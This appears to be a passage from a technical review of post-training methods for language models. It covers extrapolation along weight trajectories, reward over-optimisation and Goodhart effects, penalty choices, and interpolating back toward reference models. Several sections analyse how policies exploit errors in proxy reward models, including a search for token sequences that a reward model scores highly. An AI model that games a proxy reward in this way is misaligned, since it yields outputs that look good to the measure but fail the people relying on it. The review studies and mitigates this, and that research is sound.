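Reinforcement learning with checkable answers offers a cleaner test of prediction, because researchers can extrapolate from early checkpoints and compare the result with later ones. Wang and colleagues, whose logit extrapolation the previous section described, also fitted a straight line to each weight's value over training steps. They studied twelve reinforcement learning runs, using three algorithms and models of up to 32 billion parameters. The median R² was between 0.73 and 0.87 in every run, compared with 0.43 in a run of supervised fine-tuning.

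R² makes anything that drifts look more linear than it is. A random walk, fitted in the same way, has an R² of about 0.44 on average. The weights in the supervised run therefore followed a path no straighter than a random walk, but the paths in the reinforcement learning runs were clearly straighter.

Wang and colleagues think noise in the training signal keeps the path straight. A single right-or-wrong mark gives every token in an answer the same credit, so much of each update is accidental and cancels out over many steps. The rest pushes steadily toward the kinds of answer that were already succeeding. To test this, they added noise to supervised fine-tuning by randomly reversing the sign of the loss on individual tokens, and the median R² rose from 0.43 to 0.58.

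They also prove a version of this claim for GRPO, assuming that the weights stay close to their starting values. If p is the share of answers that are right, the gradient stays close to

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\; v,$$

where v is the average direction that makes the starting model's successful answers more likely. The factor in front of v rises from 0.5 when p is 20% to 2 when p is 80%. The theorem therefore explains why the direction would stay constant, but not why the speed would.

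To test the prediction, they drew a line through the weights at steps 0 and 300 of the DeepScaleR run and extended it. If step 300 is λ = 1, accuracy on AIME24 peaked at around λ = 3, or step 900 on this line, and then fell. Any error in the estimated direction grows in proportion to λ.

To limit that error, Wang and colleagues alternated short stretches of real training with extrapolation. With 20 real steps followed by 100 extrapolated ones, the model passed 38% on AIME24 after 180 real steps, while ordinary training needed 1,100. When they instead raised the learning rate tenfold, AIME24 accuracy fell from 42% to 32%. A single gradient has a correlation of less than 0.03 with the overall direction of training, so larger steps mostly amplify the noise. A line between two distant checkpoints averages out much of that noise.

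### RELEX: how far a forecast reaches

*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduced RELEX, which filters out more of the noise. For each weight matrix, RELEX records the change from the starting model at every early step. It then uses singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a table of numbers into its main patterns, to find the direction that accounts for most of the change. RELEX fits a straight line to the checkpoints' positions along this direction and extends the line to a later step. It then moves the starting weights in that direction by the predicted amount.

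They trained three Qwen models with GRPO on MATH, a set of competition problems, at β = 0.001. Training lasted 500 steps, by which time the scores had levelled off. RELEX used only the first 75 steps for the two smaller models and the first 100 for the largest. The averages cover MATH and five harder competition benchmarks:

| Model | MATH: start | Full training | ExPO | RELEX | Average: full training | RELEX |
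|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2 | 71.5 | 67.7 | 71.6 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.0 | 85.5 | 82.7 | 85.6 | 42.3 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.9 | 88.5 | 85.5 | 87.4 | 47.1 | 46.2 |

RELEX came close to the fully trained models with 15% to 20% of the training. ExPO extrapolated from the same early part of the run and was 3 to 4 points behind full training on MATH. Filtering the noise accounts for only part of RELEX's lead over ExPO, because the 1.5B model still scored 70.7% when Wei and colleagues fitted the lines to its raw weights.

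The paper's abstract reports continued improvement at 10 to 20 times the observed range, with the example of seeing 50 steps and extrapolating to 1,000. The detailed results on MATH do not support this:

| Model | Steps seen | At step 500 | At step 750 | At step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50 | 70.8 | 70.8 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 125 | 70.9 | 71.7 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50 | 84.1 | 82.5 | 78.3 |
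| Qwen3-4B | 125 | 83.7 | 73.8 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 84.7 | 57.4 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 125 | 87.5 | 88.0 | 85.6 |

When extrapolated from 50 steps of training, all three models were worse at step 1,000 than at step 500, and the 8B model fell far below its starting score of 73.9%. Extrapolating from 125 steps largely solved the problem for two models but made it worse for the 4B model. Wei and colleagues conclude that developers have to test the choice of window for each model family.

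RELEX predicted the score much better than it predicted the weights. For the 1.5B model at step 100, the predicted change in the weights had a cosine similarity of 0.72 with the real change, where 1 would mean the same direction, and was 1.26 times as long. By step 500, the similarity had fallen to 0.35 and the predicted change was 2.7 times as long as the real one. Multiplying the two step-500 figures suggests that the prediction included roughly 95% of the real change. It also included a sideways movement about 2.5 times as large as the real change. (Both estimates are approximate because the figures are averages over many weight matrices.) The extrapolated model still matched full training on MATH, so most of the sideways movement did little harm at that distance, but such errors may explain why the model breaks down when extrapolated further.

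Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, found less regularity. They fitted lines to the main direction of change over the first ten checkpoints and used them to predict the next five. For more than half of the updates, R² was below zero, meaning the line predicted worse than a constant equal to the average. This is consistent with the high R² values from the other two projects, which measured R² on the same steps they used to fit the lines. Extrapolation requires predicting steps outside the fit, which is harder.

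Their own method trains a small network to predict the change over the next 50 steps, applies 1.5 times that change, and then returns to ordinary reinforcement learning for 100 steps. After 250 real steps in total, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 24.2% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 24.0% after 400 ordinary steps.

### Past the end of the run

An extrapolated model that matches the finished one with fewer training steps saves computing time, but it has to beat the finished one to suggest that the run stopped short. On MATH, RELEX barely did so. Across all the windows Wei and colleagues tried, the 1.5B model's best score beyond step 500 was 71.7%, compared with 71.5% for the finished run. The 4B and 8B models never matched their finished runs beyond that step.

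*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar limit. Its forecasts from the first 40% of training came within about 2 points of the finished models on average, and within 0.1 points in the best case. The researchers also took the main direction of change from a finished run and varied how far the model moved along it. Accuracy rose quickly, levelled off and peaked at about 0.7 times the length of the full change, with no benefit from going further. Because they had first lengthened this component to match the full change, 0.7 may be close to its natural size.

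Some extrapolated models have outperformed models from finished training runs. After 1,200 real training steps, Wang and colleagues' alternating method averaged 46.8% on three mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark, compared with 45.9% for converged ordinary training. The gain came from mathematics, and the programming score fell slightly. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) describes SURGE, which builds new models from the stored updates of a finished run. These models were more accurate than the run's best checkpoint in tests ranging from a 1.5B mathematics model to a 7B coding model. SURGE uses updates from the whole run, so its success may come from finding a better direction rather than going further in the old one.

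RELEX's training runs ended when scores stopped improving, and extrapolating further gained almost nothing. Zephyr's DPO run ended after one pass over the data, whether or not the model was still improving, and extrapolation gained almost 3 points. This difference, like the gains for SimPO, suggests that many of ExPO's improvements make up for short training more than for the KL penalty. The comparison is loose because the RELEX runs also used a very small β and a reward that a program could check. Wang and colleagues leave open whether training also follows straight lines when the reward comes from a learned model.

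## What happens when the reward is wrong

Extrapolation amplifies everything a policy learned from the proxy reward, including the proxy's errors. Whether the true reward also rises depends on how closely it is related to the proxy, both among the reference model's responses and among the responses the policy moves toward.

### Random errors

Suppose that the reference model's responses to a prompt have a proxy reward r̂ and a true reward r that are jointly Gaussian. Each then follows a bell curve, and the average true reward at a given proxy reward lies on a straight line. The optimal policy weights each response by exp(s r̂), where s is 1/β, or λ/β after extrapolation. This weighting shifts the averages of a joint Gaussian but leaves its variances and covariance unchanged:

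$$\text{proxy gain} = s\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat r), \qquad \text{true gain} = s\,\mathrm{Cov}(r,\hat r), \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}s^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat r).$$

As long as the covariance is positive, the true reward rises in proportion to s and never turns down. Each unit of proxy gain brings q units of true gain, where

$$q = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,\hat r)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)}$$

is the slope of a regression that predicts the true reward from the proxy. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, q is the variance of the true reward divided by the sum of the two variances. Gao and colleagues derive the same fraction. When the noise varies as much as the true reward does, q is 0.5, and half of the apparent gain is real.

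The true gain also equals the correlation between the proxy and true rewards times σ√(2·KL), where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that no policy can gain more than σ√(2·KL) when true rewards are Gaussian. Optimizing a noisy proxy therefore achieves the same share of the maximum gain at every KL distance, and that share equals the correlation.

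This kind of noise makes optimisation less efficient but not harmful. The true reward will start to fall only if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are fairly common, or if the correlation fails away from the reference model.

### The best step when distance has a cost

Moving away from the reference can also do damage that the true reward does not measure, such as the loss of abilities that the preference data never test. Suppose each unit of divergence costs k units of true reward. The net benefit is then

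$$s\,\mathrm{Cov}(r,\hat r) - \tfrac{k}{2}\,s^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat r),$$

which is highest at s = q/k. The best step is proportional to the regression slope, so a noisier reward calls for more shrinkage. The best β is k/q, and the best extrapolation factor for a policy trained at some other β is λ = βq/k.

The table shows an example in which the true reward and the noise both have variance 1, so q = 0.5, and each unit of divergence costs 0.5:

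| β | Proxy gain | True gain | Divergence | True gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 4 | 16 | −4 |

Extrapolating to λ = 2 moves a policy down one row, which helps a policy trained at β = 2 but removes the whole benefit for one trained at β = 1. With a perfect reward, the best β would be 0.5. A developer who chose that value without allowing for noise would get a policy no better than the reference model, even though both rewards had risen.

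The slope q has the same form as the best fraction in the one-coefficient shrinkage example, θ²/(θ² + v). q also depends on the scale of the proxy. A reward model that has already shrunk its scores to allow for their noise has a slope of 1 and needs no extra penalty. But the best divergence is the same at any scale. It equals the squared correlation times σ²/(2k²), which is 1 in this example and would be 2 with a perfect reward.

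### When errors depend on quality

A more general rule does not require Gaussian rewards. For policies of the form π_ref × exp(s r̂), the average true reward changes with s at a rate equal to the covariance of the true and proxy rewards under the current policy. The average true reward therefore falls when the policy's responses with higher proxy rewards tend to be worse. The covariance under the reference model determines only the first small step away from s = 0.

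By this rule, independent errors in the proxy cannot make the true reward fall as β decreases. If the proxy r̂ is the true reward r plus an independent error e, the weight exp(s r̂) is exp(s r) times exp(s e). The second factor does not shift probability between good and bad responses, so the average true reward is the same as a perfect proxy would give at that β. The errors do increase the divergence needed to reach that reward.

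*Catastrophic Goodhart* gives an example in which the errors do depend on quality. True rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact for responses whose true reward is above 1 or below −1. For all other responses it adds an error with standard deviation 2, which averages zero at every level of quality. Suppose a developer keeps only responses with a proxy reward above some threshold. We can calculate their average true reward:

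| Threshold | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.32 |

At first, raising the threshold removes poor responses. As it rises further, most of the responses that pass are mediocre ones with large positive errors, because excellent responses with a true reward of 3 or 4 are even rarer. The paper gives the average true reward at very high thresholds as 0, but it slowly climbs back toward 1. With independent errors of the same kind, it would have risen without limit. The proxy in this example has no bias at any level of quality, so an unbiased reward model can still lead to over-optimisation.

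### Heavy tails

In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with almost no divergence from that model. Suppose one in a billion of the reference model's responses has a proxy reward of 1,000 because of an error, and the rest average zero. A policy that produces this response once in every thousand responses raises the average proxy reward by 1 at a divergence of only 0.013, but the other 999 responses are no better than before.

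This requires a much larger divergence if the reward is normally distributed. A response 10 standard deviations above average then has a probability of about 10⁻²³. Producing it one time in ten would also raise the average by 1, but the divergence would be about 5.

Limiting the divergence does not help against heavy-tailed reward errors, because the policy can use all of the permitted divergence to exploit rare errors. The paper argues that methods that hold the divergence at a target value, as Ziegler and colleagues did, are likely to end with a true reward near the reference model's. Capping the proxy reward would prevent this. If errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and true quality has no upper limit, a weak enough penalty can make the true reward arbitrarily high.

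To see which case applies, the researchers scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models. They also used the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by Llama-2-7B-Chat. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal. They then searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. Using the best one in 1% of responses would add 13.4 units of divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.03. A stronger search might find worse errors, but these results suggest light tails. The researchers therefore suspect that the downturns other teams have observed come from errors that depend on quality.

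### Measuring the downturn

Gao and colleagues provided the classic measurements in 2022. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on labels from the 6-billion-parameter gold model. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, mostly with no KL penalty. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward under reinforcement learning followed

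$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. The Gaussian model would give a straight line in d, so b measures how far the proxy departs from that model.

Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the peak is at d = 4.48:

| Distance d | KL divergence | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2.24 | 5 | 1.52 |
| 4.48 | 20 | 1.79 |
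| 8.96 | 80 | 1.10 |
| 12.18 | 148 | 0 |

For any a and b, stopping at half the best distance gives up 15% of the possible gain, while going to twice the best distance gives up 39%. A developer who is equally likely to undershoot or overshoot by a factor of two should therefore prefer to stop short. For small changes to the policy, d is proportional to λ, so within the first three rows, doubling λ would move a policy down one row.

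The peak's location is also hard to predict because it depends strongly on b. In this example, reducing b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a divergence of 20 to 106. In the experiments, b fell smoothly as the reward model grew, while a stayed about constant.

Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to the policy leaving the range of responses the proxy was trained on. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after the extra length stops helping. A related problem appeared in the ExPO experiments. When the model was first trained on the most length-biased pairs, extrapolation could add little.

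As the first section described, the KL penalty affected the gold reward much as early stopping would. It raised the proxy reward at a given distance from the reference model without a matching rise in the gold reward, so the gap between the two widened. In this setting, a policy undershoots if it stops short of the distance at which the gold reward peaks. A large β is evidence of undershoot only because it tends to keep the policy close to the reference model.

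A divergence from the reference model that is safe for one method or model size may not be safe for another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The two methods looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy rewards. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. Its Pythia models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters drifted steadily from the reference without immediate collapse, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model was severely over-optimised at similar divergences.

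Collecting new labels should let a policy go further. Gao and colleagues calculated that training a new reward model k times along the way would raise the gold reward at distance d by b d log k, assuming that a and b stay the same and that distances add up. This would move the peak k times further out. Extrapolation covers the extra distance without new labels, so it doesn't get this benefit.

### How much distance the data support

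Aouad and colleagues ask how the divergence budget should grow with the number of comparisons, M. In their theoretical model, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ \mathrm{KL})}.$$

A policy that diverges too little from the reference model doesn't use all the information in the data. Divergence beyond about log M doesn't increase the true reward, and it risks over-optimisation if the proxy is imperfect. The limit is logarithmic because comparisons can identify good responses only among those they cover, and the best of m random draws from a normal distribution improves only with the square root of log m.

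The bounds justify between 1.2 and 2.3 more units of divergence from the reference model for each tenfold increase in data. This is a reason to lower β slowly as the dataset grows.

To test the model, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then reweighted 8,192 sampled responses to each of 128 prompts by exp(r̂/β). This approximates the optimal policy directly, so incomplete policy training cannot affect the results. The highest gold reward across values of β rose almost linearly with √(log M), with an R² between 0.97 and 0.99. When they added noise that reversed a third of the labels, the R² was still about 0.95.

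The slow growth is better established than the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost as well (0.988 compared with 0.991), while √M and M fitted much worse. The best β in the experiment was also chosen using the gold reward, which developers working with human preferences do not have.

### Over-optimisation in DPO

DPO can also overshoot. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports experiments with DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method whose loss stops increasing a pair's margin once it is large enough. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

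For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the divergence increased. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted these curves with half the error of a parabola in the KL divergence, though a parabola in d did about as well. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost immediately, and the largest was more resistant. IPO stayed closer to the reference model than the other methods did at the same β, and the largest IPO model's win rate fell little or not at all.

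With weak penalties, most runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass over the data, so even a short run can overshoot. This fits the DeRa result on the same kind of task, where the best λ for a DPO model was below 1. But Zephyr still gained from extrapolation after a full pass over different data, so you can't tell which side of the peak a model is on from the length of the run alone.

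The usual training statistics did not help locate the peak in win rate. Among models of the same size, neither the DPO loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was clearly related to the win rate. Lower loss on the preference data is therefore weak evidence that a policy should move further from the reference model.

The paper traces the problem to responses that don't appear in the preference data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, the reference model gives the first two equal probability, and the data contain two comparisons between them, with each winning once. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities, so a policy that gives each of them 50% has the same loss as one that gives each 0.5% and the third response 99%. The preference data don't determine how much probability the third response gets. In a real model, that depends partly on the starting weights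 and the network's structure.

### Where the data are thin

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the KL penalty is too weak to protect against this kind of error. A response that the reference rarely produces appears in few or no comparisons, so its estimated reward may be badly wrong. At β = 0.1, as shown earlier, a reward gap of 1 multiplies a response's odds by about 22,000.

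In a simplified version of their example, the reference model answers one prompt with response A 50% of the time, B and C 0.05% of the time each, and D the rest of the time. The true rewards are 0.5 for A, 1 for B, and 0 for C and D. Developers collect 1,000 comparisons of the reference model's responses, split evenly between this prompt and another. There is about a 37% chance that the comparisons for this prompt include neither B nor C. The data then can't show which of the two is good, and a reward model may score C above B.

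The remedy Huang and colleagues propose adds a second penalty, the χ² divergence, which grows with the average ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference's. KL uses the logarithm of that ratio, so it penalises large ratios much less. The table shows the best policy for the mistaken reward under each penalty, with C as the worthless response that the reward model scores at 1:

| β | KL: gives C | KL: true reward | KL and χ²: gives C | KL and χ²: true reward |
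|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.43 | 0.3% | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.02 | 0.5% | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.00 | 2.4% | 0.49 |

The reference's true reward is 0.25, so with the KL penalty alone, β = 0.05 leaves the policy much worse than where it started. A β of 0.1 is safer here but limits improvement elsewhere. Suppose that on the other prompt, the reference gives the best response a probability of 50%, and that response's reward is only 0.05 higher than the rest. At β = 0.1, the KL-penalised policy raises this probability only to 62%. With the χ² penalty added, β can be as low as 0.01 without the policy collapsing on the first prompt, and the probability of the best response on the other prompt rises to 96%.

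With the KL penalty alone, then, any β that prevents over-optimisation on one prompt can cause undershoot on another. In the full version of this example, Huang and colleagues prove that with n comparisons, the KL-penalised policy's shortfall shrinks no faster than 1/log n, whatever β is, while the shortfall of their own policy shrinks as fast as 1/√n. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million halves 1/log n but divides 1/√n by about 32. Extrapolating with λ = 2 makes the problem with KL worse because it squares every ratio before rescaling, so a response that training made 100 times as likely becomes 10,000 times as likely before rescaling.

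Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. It replaces the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm, and limits how large the resulting difference between two responses can be. They compared it with DPO on Reddit summaries, using three random seeds:

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
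| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

When the penalty was weak, DPO collapsed but χPO did not. But at the standard setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference between them was within the margin of error. χPO's best result at β = 0.005 was below its best at 0.05 (52.8% compared with 56.5%), so the experiment does not show that a better penalty lets a policy benefit from moving further from the reference model. Part of χPO's advantage at low β may come from a stronger total penalty, since χPO adds the χ² term to KL at the same β.

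### When first-order estimates are too optimistic

A developer might try to predict whether the next step will help by measuring how the proxy reward currently relates to the true reward. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this on tasks that no program can check. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and graded them, and its grades were the proxy reward. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, gave the expert scores that stood in for the true reward. Training had no KL penalty.

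Their simplest estimate is the covariance rule from earlier in this section, under which the expert reward should change in proportion to the average product of the two rewards, each centred per prompt. A second version uses the gradient of the expert reward and the actual change in the weights. Both are first-order approximations, like the Taylor expansion behind ExPO.

The estimates tended to be too high, and their sum over a run overwhelmingly predicted improvement even while the expert reward was falling. In one sharp drop, the gradient-based estimate correctly predicted a decrease but was much too small. Ye and Benton suggest that quality can collapse much faster than it improves, for example when stories become incoherent or far too long. The covariance rule is also exact only if each response's probability changes according to its own proxy reward, but updating a network's weights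 changes the probabilities of many responses at once.

These estimates covered single training steps. ExPO applies the same kind of approximation to a move that may be several times as long as the whole training run, so its errors could be larger. A positive correlation between the proxy and true rewards at λ = 1 is therefore not enough to justify extrapolation.

The correlation also fell during training, and faster with proxies that were easier to exploit. With the original proxy, the expert reward rose at first and then declined within a few hundred steps. Even when Ye and Benton stopped at the best checkpoint, the model achieved only 8% of the improvement from training directly on expert scores. In a second task, where Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments, the figure was 39%.

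Repeatedly fine-tuning the proxy on the expert's written feedback as the policy changed raised these figures to between 80% and 100%. A proxy fine-tuned only on the expert's scores was much easier to exploit. Putting the written feedback in the proxy's prompt, without fine-tuning, recovered at most about 35% in either task. Ye and Benton then restarted training from the original policy, using proxies fine-tuned in different rounds of feedback. Near the starting point, all agreed with the expert about equally well. After several hundred steps, the later proxies agreed with the expert more closely, and only they recovered the full improvement.

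## When moving back toward the reference is better

A policy can move too far from the reference even when its reward is accurate, because preference training also changes abilities that the reward doesn't measure. If those abilities get worse as the policy moves away from the reference, the best model for someone who needs them has a λ below 1. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax. InstructGPT's drop on public benchmarks was an early example, and ExPO usually increased such losses.

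### Averaging the weights from before and after

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, measured the alignment tax, meaning the abilities a model loses during alignment, on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model. They fine-tuned it on example conversations, then aligned it using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model scored them, and the model was fine-tuned on the highest-scoring response to each prompt. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept getting worse. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell, so the best stopping point depended on the test.

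They remedied this by averaging the weights from before and after alignment, which is interpolation at a λ between 0 and 1. They compared this with stopping after fewer rounds, penalising changes to the weights, training only a low-rank update, and distilling from the original model. All of these methods reduced the tax but also lowered the reward. Averaging offered a better trade-off than nearly all the others, including a penalty on the squared change in the weights, which is a ridge penalty centred on the reference model.

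Lin and colleagues also compared averaging with the KL penalty, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with β = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Larger values of β reduced the tax somewhat, but averaging reduced it much more at the same reward. This is surprising in theory, because for a fully trained policy, lowering λ in the output probabilities has exactly the same effect as raising β. But these runs were far from that ideal. PPO training kept collapsing, and the team had to restart it from checkpoints saved before each collapse. Averaging may have done better partly because it needs only one good run, while each new β needs its own.

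### Different layers, different λ

Averaging only the lowest eight of the model's 26 layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores, so training had apparently moved those layers too far even for maximising the reward. Lin and colleagues suggest that the lower layers hold features useful for both kinds of task. If the two versions of the model rely on different features, they tend to fail on different inputs, so a mixture is more reliable than either.

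They therefore divided the layers into three groups and gave each its own λ. They kept the average λ fixed and chose the three values that made the aligned model's own high-reward responses most probable. This gave a better trade-off than a single λ. With six or nine groups, the reward rose further but reading comprehension fell, probably because the extra settings overfitted to the reward.

Lin and colleagues recommend an average λ of 0.2, which by their formula keeps a fifth of the change made by preference training. On Zephyr-7B beta, the layer-wise version at this setting raised reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9, translation from 36.6 to 37.2, and the raw AlpacaEval win rate from 8.1% to 9.3%.

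ExPO moved the same model in the opposite direction, to λ = 1.1, and the model's win rate also rose, from 10.2% to 11.1%. The two projects' scores for the unmodified model differ by 2.1 points, more than either gain, so neither result shows which side of the peak Zephyr is on. A best λ as low as 0.2 is also hard to reconcile with ExPO's finding that open models' reward scores generally rise between 0 and 1.

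### WARP: going further, then coming back

In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) made moving back a regular part of training. They started from a supervised version of Google's Gemma 7B and trained two policies on the same prompts in different orders. Each run used β = 0.1 and a slowly moving reference. They then merged the two policies and interpolated from the merged model toward the starting weights, usually with λ = 0.3 (the paper's η). The next round started from the resulting model.

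WARP's merging step includes an extrapolation. The two runs changed the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, so an ordinary average of the two changes is about 0.71 times as long as either. WARP uses spherical interpolation, which restores the original length. For perpendicular changes of equal length, this is the same as extrapolating the ordinary average to λ = 1.41. If reward rises linearly with small changes in the weights, the merged model should gain 1.41 times as much reward as either policy. In the experiments, it got a higher reward than both, at a slightly larger divergence.

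Moving back then reduced the divergence proportionally more than the reward gain. The small-change approximation predicts this for any trained policy. At λ = 0.3, for example, the policy would keep 30% of the reward gain but only 9% of the divergence. More informatively, the interpolated models had higher rewards than the original training runs had reached at the same divergence. Training for longer and then moving further back therefore worked better than stopping early, even at low divergence.

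In WARP, a λ below 1 improves the trade-off between reward and divergence but lowers the reward itself, so the paper's curves do not show that the merged model had passed the point of highest reward. The curves also use the proxy reward. Ramé and colleagues had no stronger reward model to check against, and they warn that their reward model is accurate only near the supervised checkpoint.

They therefore also compared the models' answers with those of Mixtral 8x7B, a larger open model, on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5. A policy trained with the moving reference alone scored 0.07. WARP scored 0.13 after one round, 0.18 after three and 0.17 after five. WARP also got 66.8% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 55.6% for Google's release of the chat model. Neither comparison isolates the effect of moving back, since WARP also merges policies and trains for longer.

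### Confidence and variety

Post-training can also make a model overconfident. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, measured this with expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, calibration error rose from 0.02 for the pretrained Gemma-3-12B to 0.53 for the released chat model, while accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8%. Calibration worsened for all eight models they tested on MMLU-Pro. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90% without a matching rise in accuracy.

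Interpolating between the pretrained and chat models partly reversed this. At λ = 0.5, the 12B model's calibration error was 0.27, and its accuracy was 44.1%, higher than that of either the pretrained or the chat model. Intermediate models also combined usefulness and variety better on a test of creative generation.

A loss of variety may not show up in ordinary accuracy scores. Suppose a model solves each of two problems half the time. Its accuracy on one attempt is 50%, and with eight attempts it solves each problem 99.6% of the time. After more training, it always solves one problem but solves the other only 10% of the time. Accuracy on one attempt has risen to 55%, but the average chance of solving a problem within eight attempts has fallen to 78%.

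Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, found this pattern when they fine-tuned small models on worked mathematics solutions. Single-attempt accuracy kept rising with training, while success over many attempts peaked early. Averaging the final weights equally with those from the first pass over the data improved both. Stopping early or sampling more randomly increased variety but lowered single-attempt accuracy. The averaged model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning, reaching higher accuracy with less data. These experiments averaged weights from within supervised fine-tuning, so they support averaging as a technique but provide little evidence about preference training.

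Reinforcement learning can cause similar losses. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracked gains and losses separately on 500 mathematics problems from the training set. Both kept growing, so single-attempt accuracy improved only a little and success over 32 attempts fell. On programming problems, the losses stayed small. Replay during training reduced the losses on mathematics and improved both success rates.

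*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) also reports success with replay. When training replayed the original model's correct solutions as needed, the model forgot at most 4% of them, where a solution counts as forgotten if training makes it at least ten times less likely. Interpolation is therefore not the only remedy, and a model that has lost variety may have needed different training more than a smaller change from the reference.

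### Does the loss grow with distance?

If forgetting depended only on distance from the reference, moving back toward it would reliably reverse the forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) come close to this view in *RL's Razor*, based on the R² of 0.96 that Lambert's chapter cites.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a much weaker relation. Across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between divergence and the drop on other tasks was 0.52 (R² = 0.27). In some comparisons, the model that moved further did not forget more. The paper notes that the stronger result came mostly from synthetic tasks.

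How much models forget also varies. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) generally found low to moderate forgetting after training for reasoning, and larger gains in some categories. Models trained for reasoning on small datasets forgot very little.

Sometimes the reference model has already been fine-tuned for too long. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), models reasoned best on unfamiliar problems at an early checkpoint of supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning from later checkpoints recovered only part of the lost ability. Interpolating back to the end of supervised fine-tuning would not restore what the model lost before that point.

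### The best λ depends on the measure

Hu and colleagues tested Gemma-3-12B at steps of 0.1 between the pretrained model (λ = 0) and the chat model (λ = 1). Scores are percentages except for calibration error, where lower is better:

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | Best λ | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error on MMLU-Pro | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 34.7 | 33.6 | 0.2 | 35.7 |
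| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 42.4 | 39.8 | 0.4 | 44.3 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 16.3 | 55.8 | 1 | 55.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 19.4 | 77.1 | 1 | 77.1 |
| Avoiding toxic text (ToxiGen) | 43.2 | 86.4 | 1 | 86.4 |

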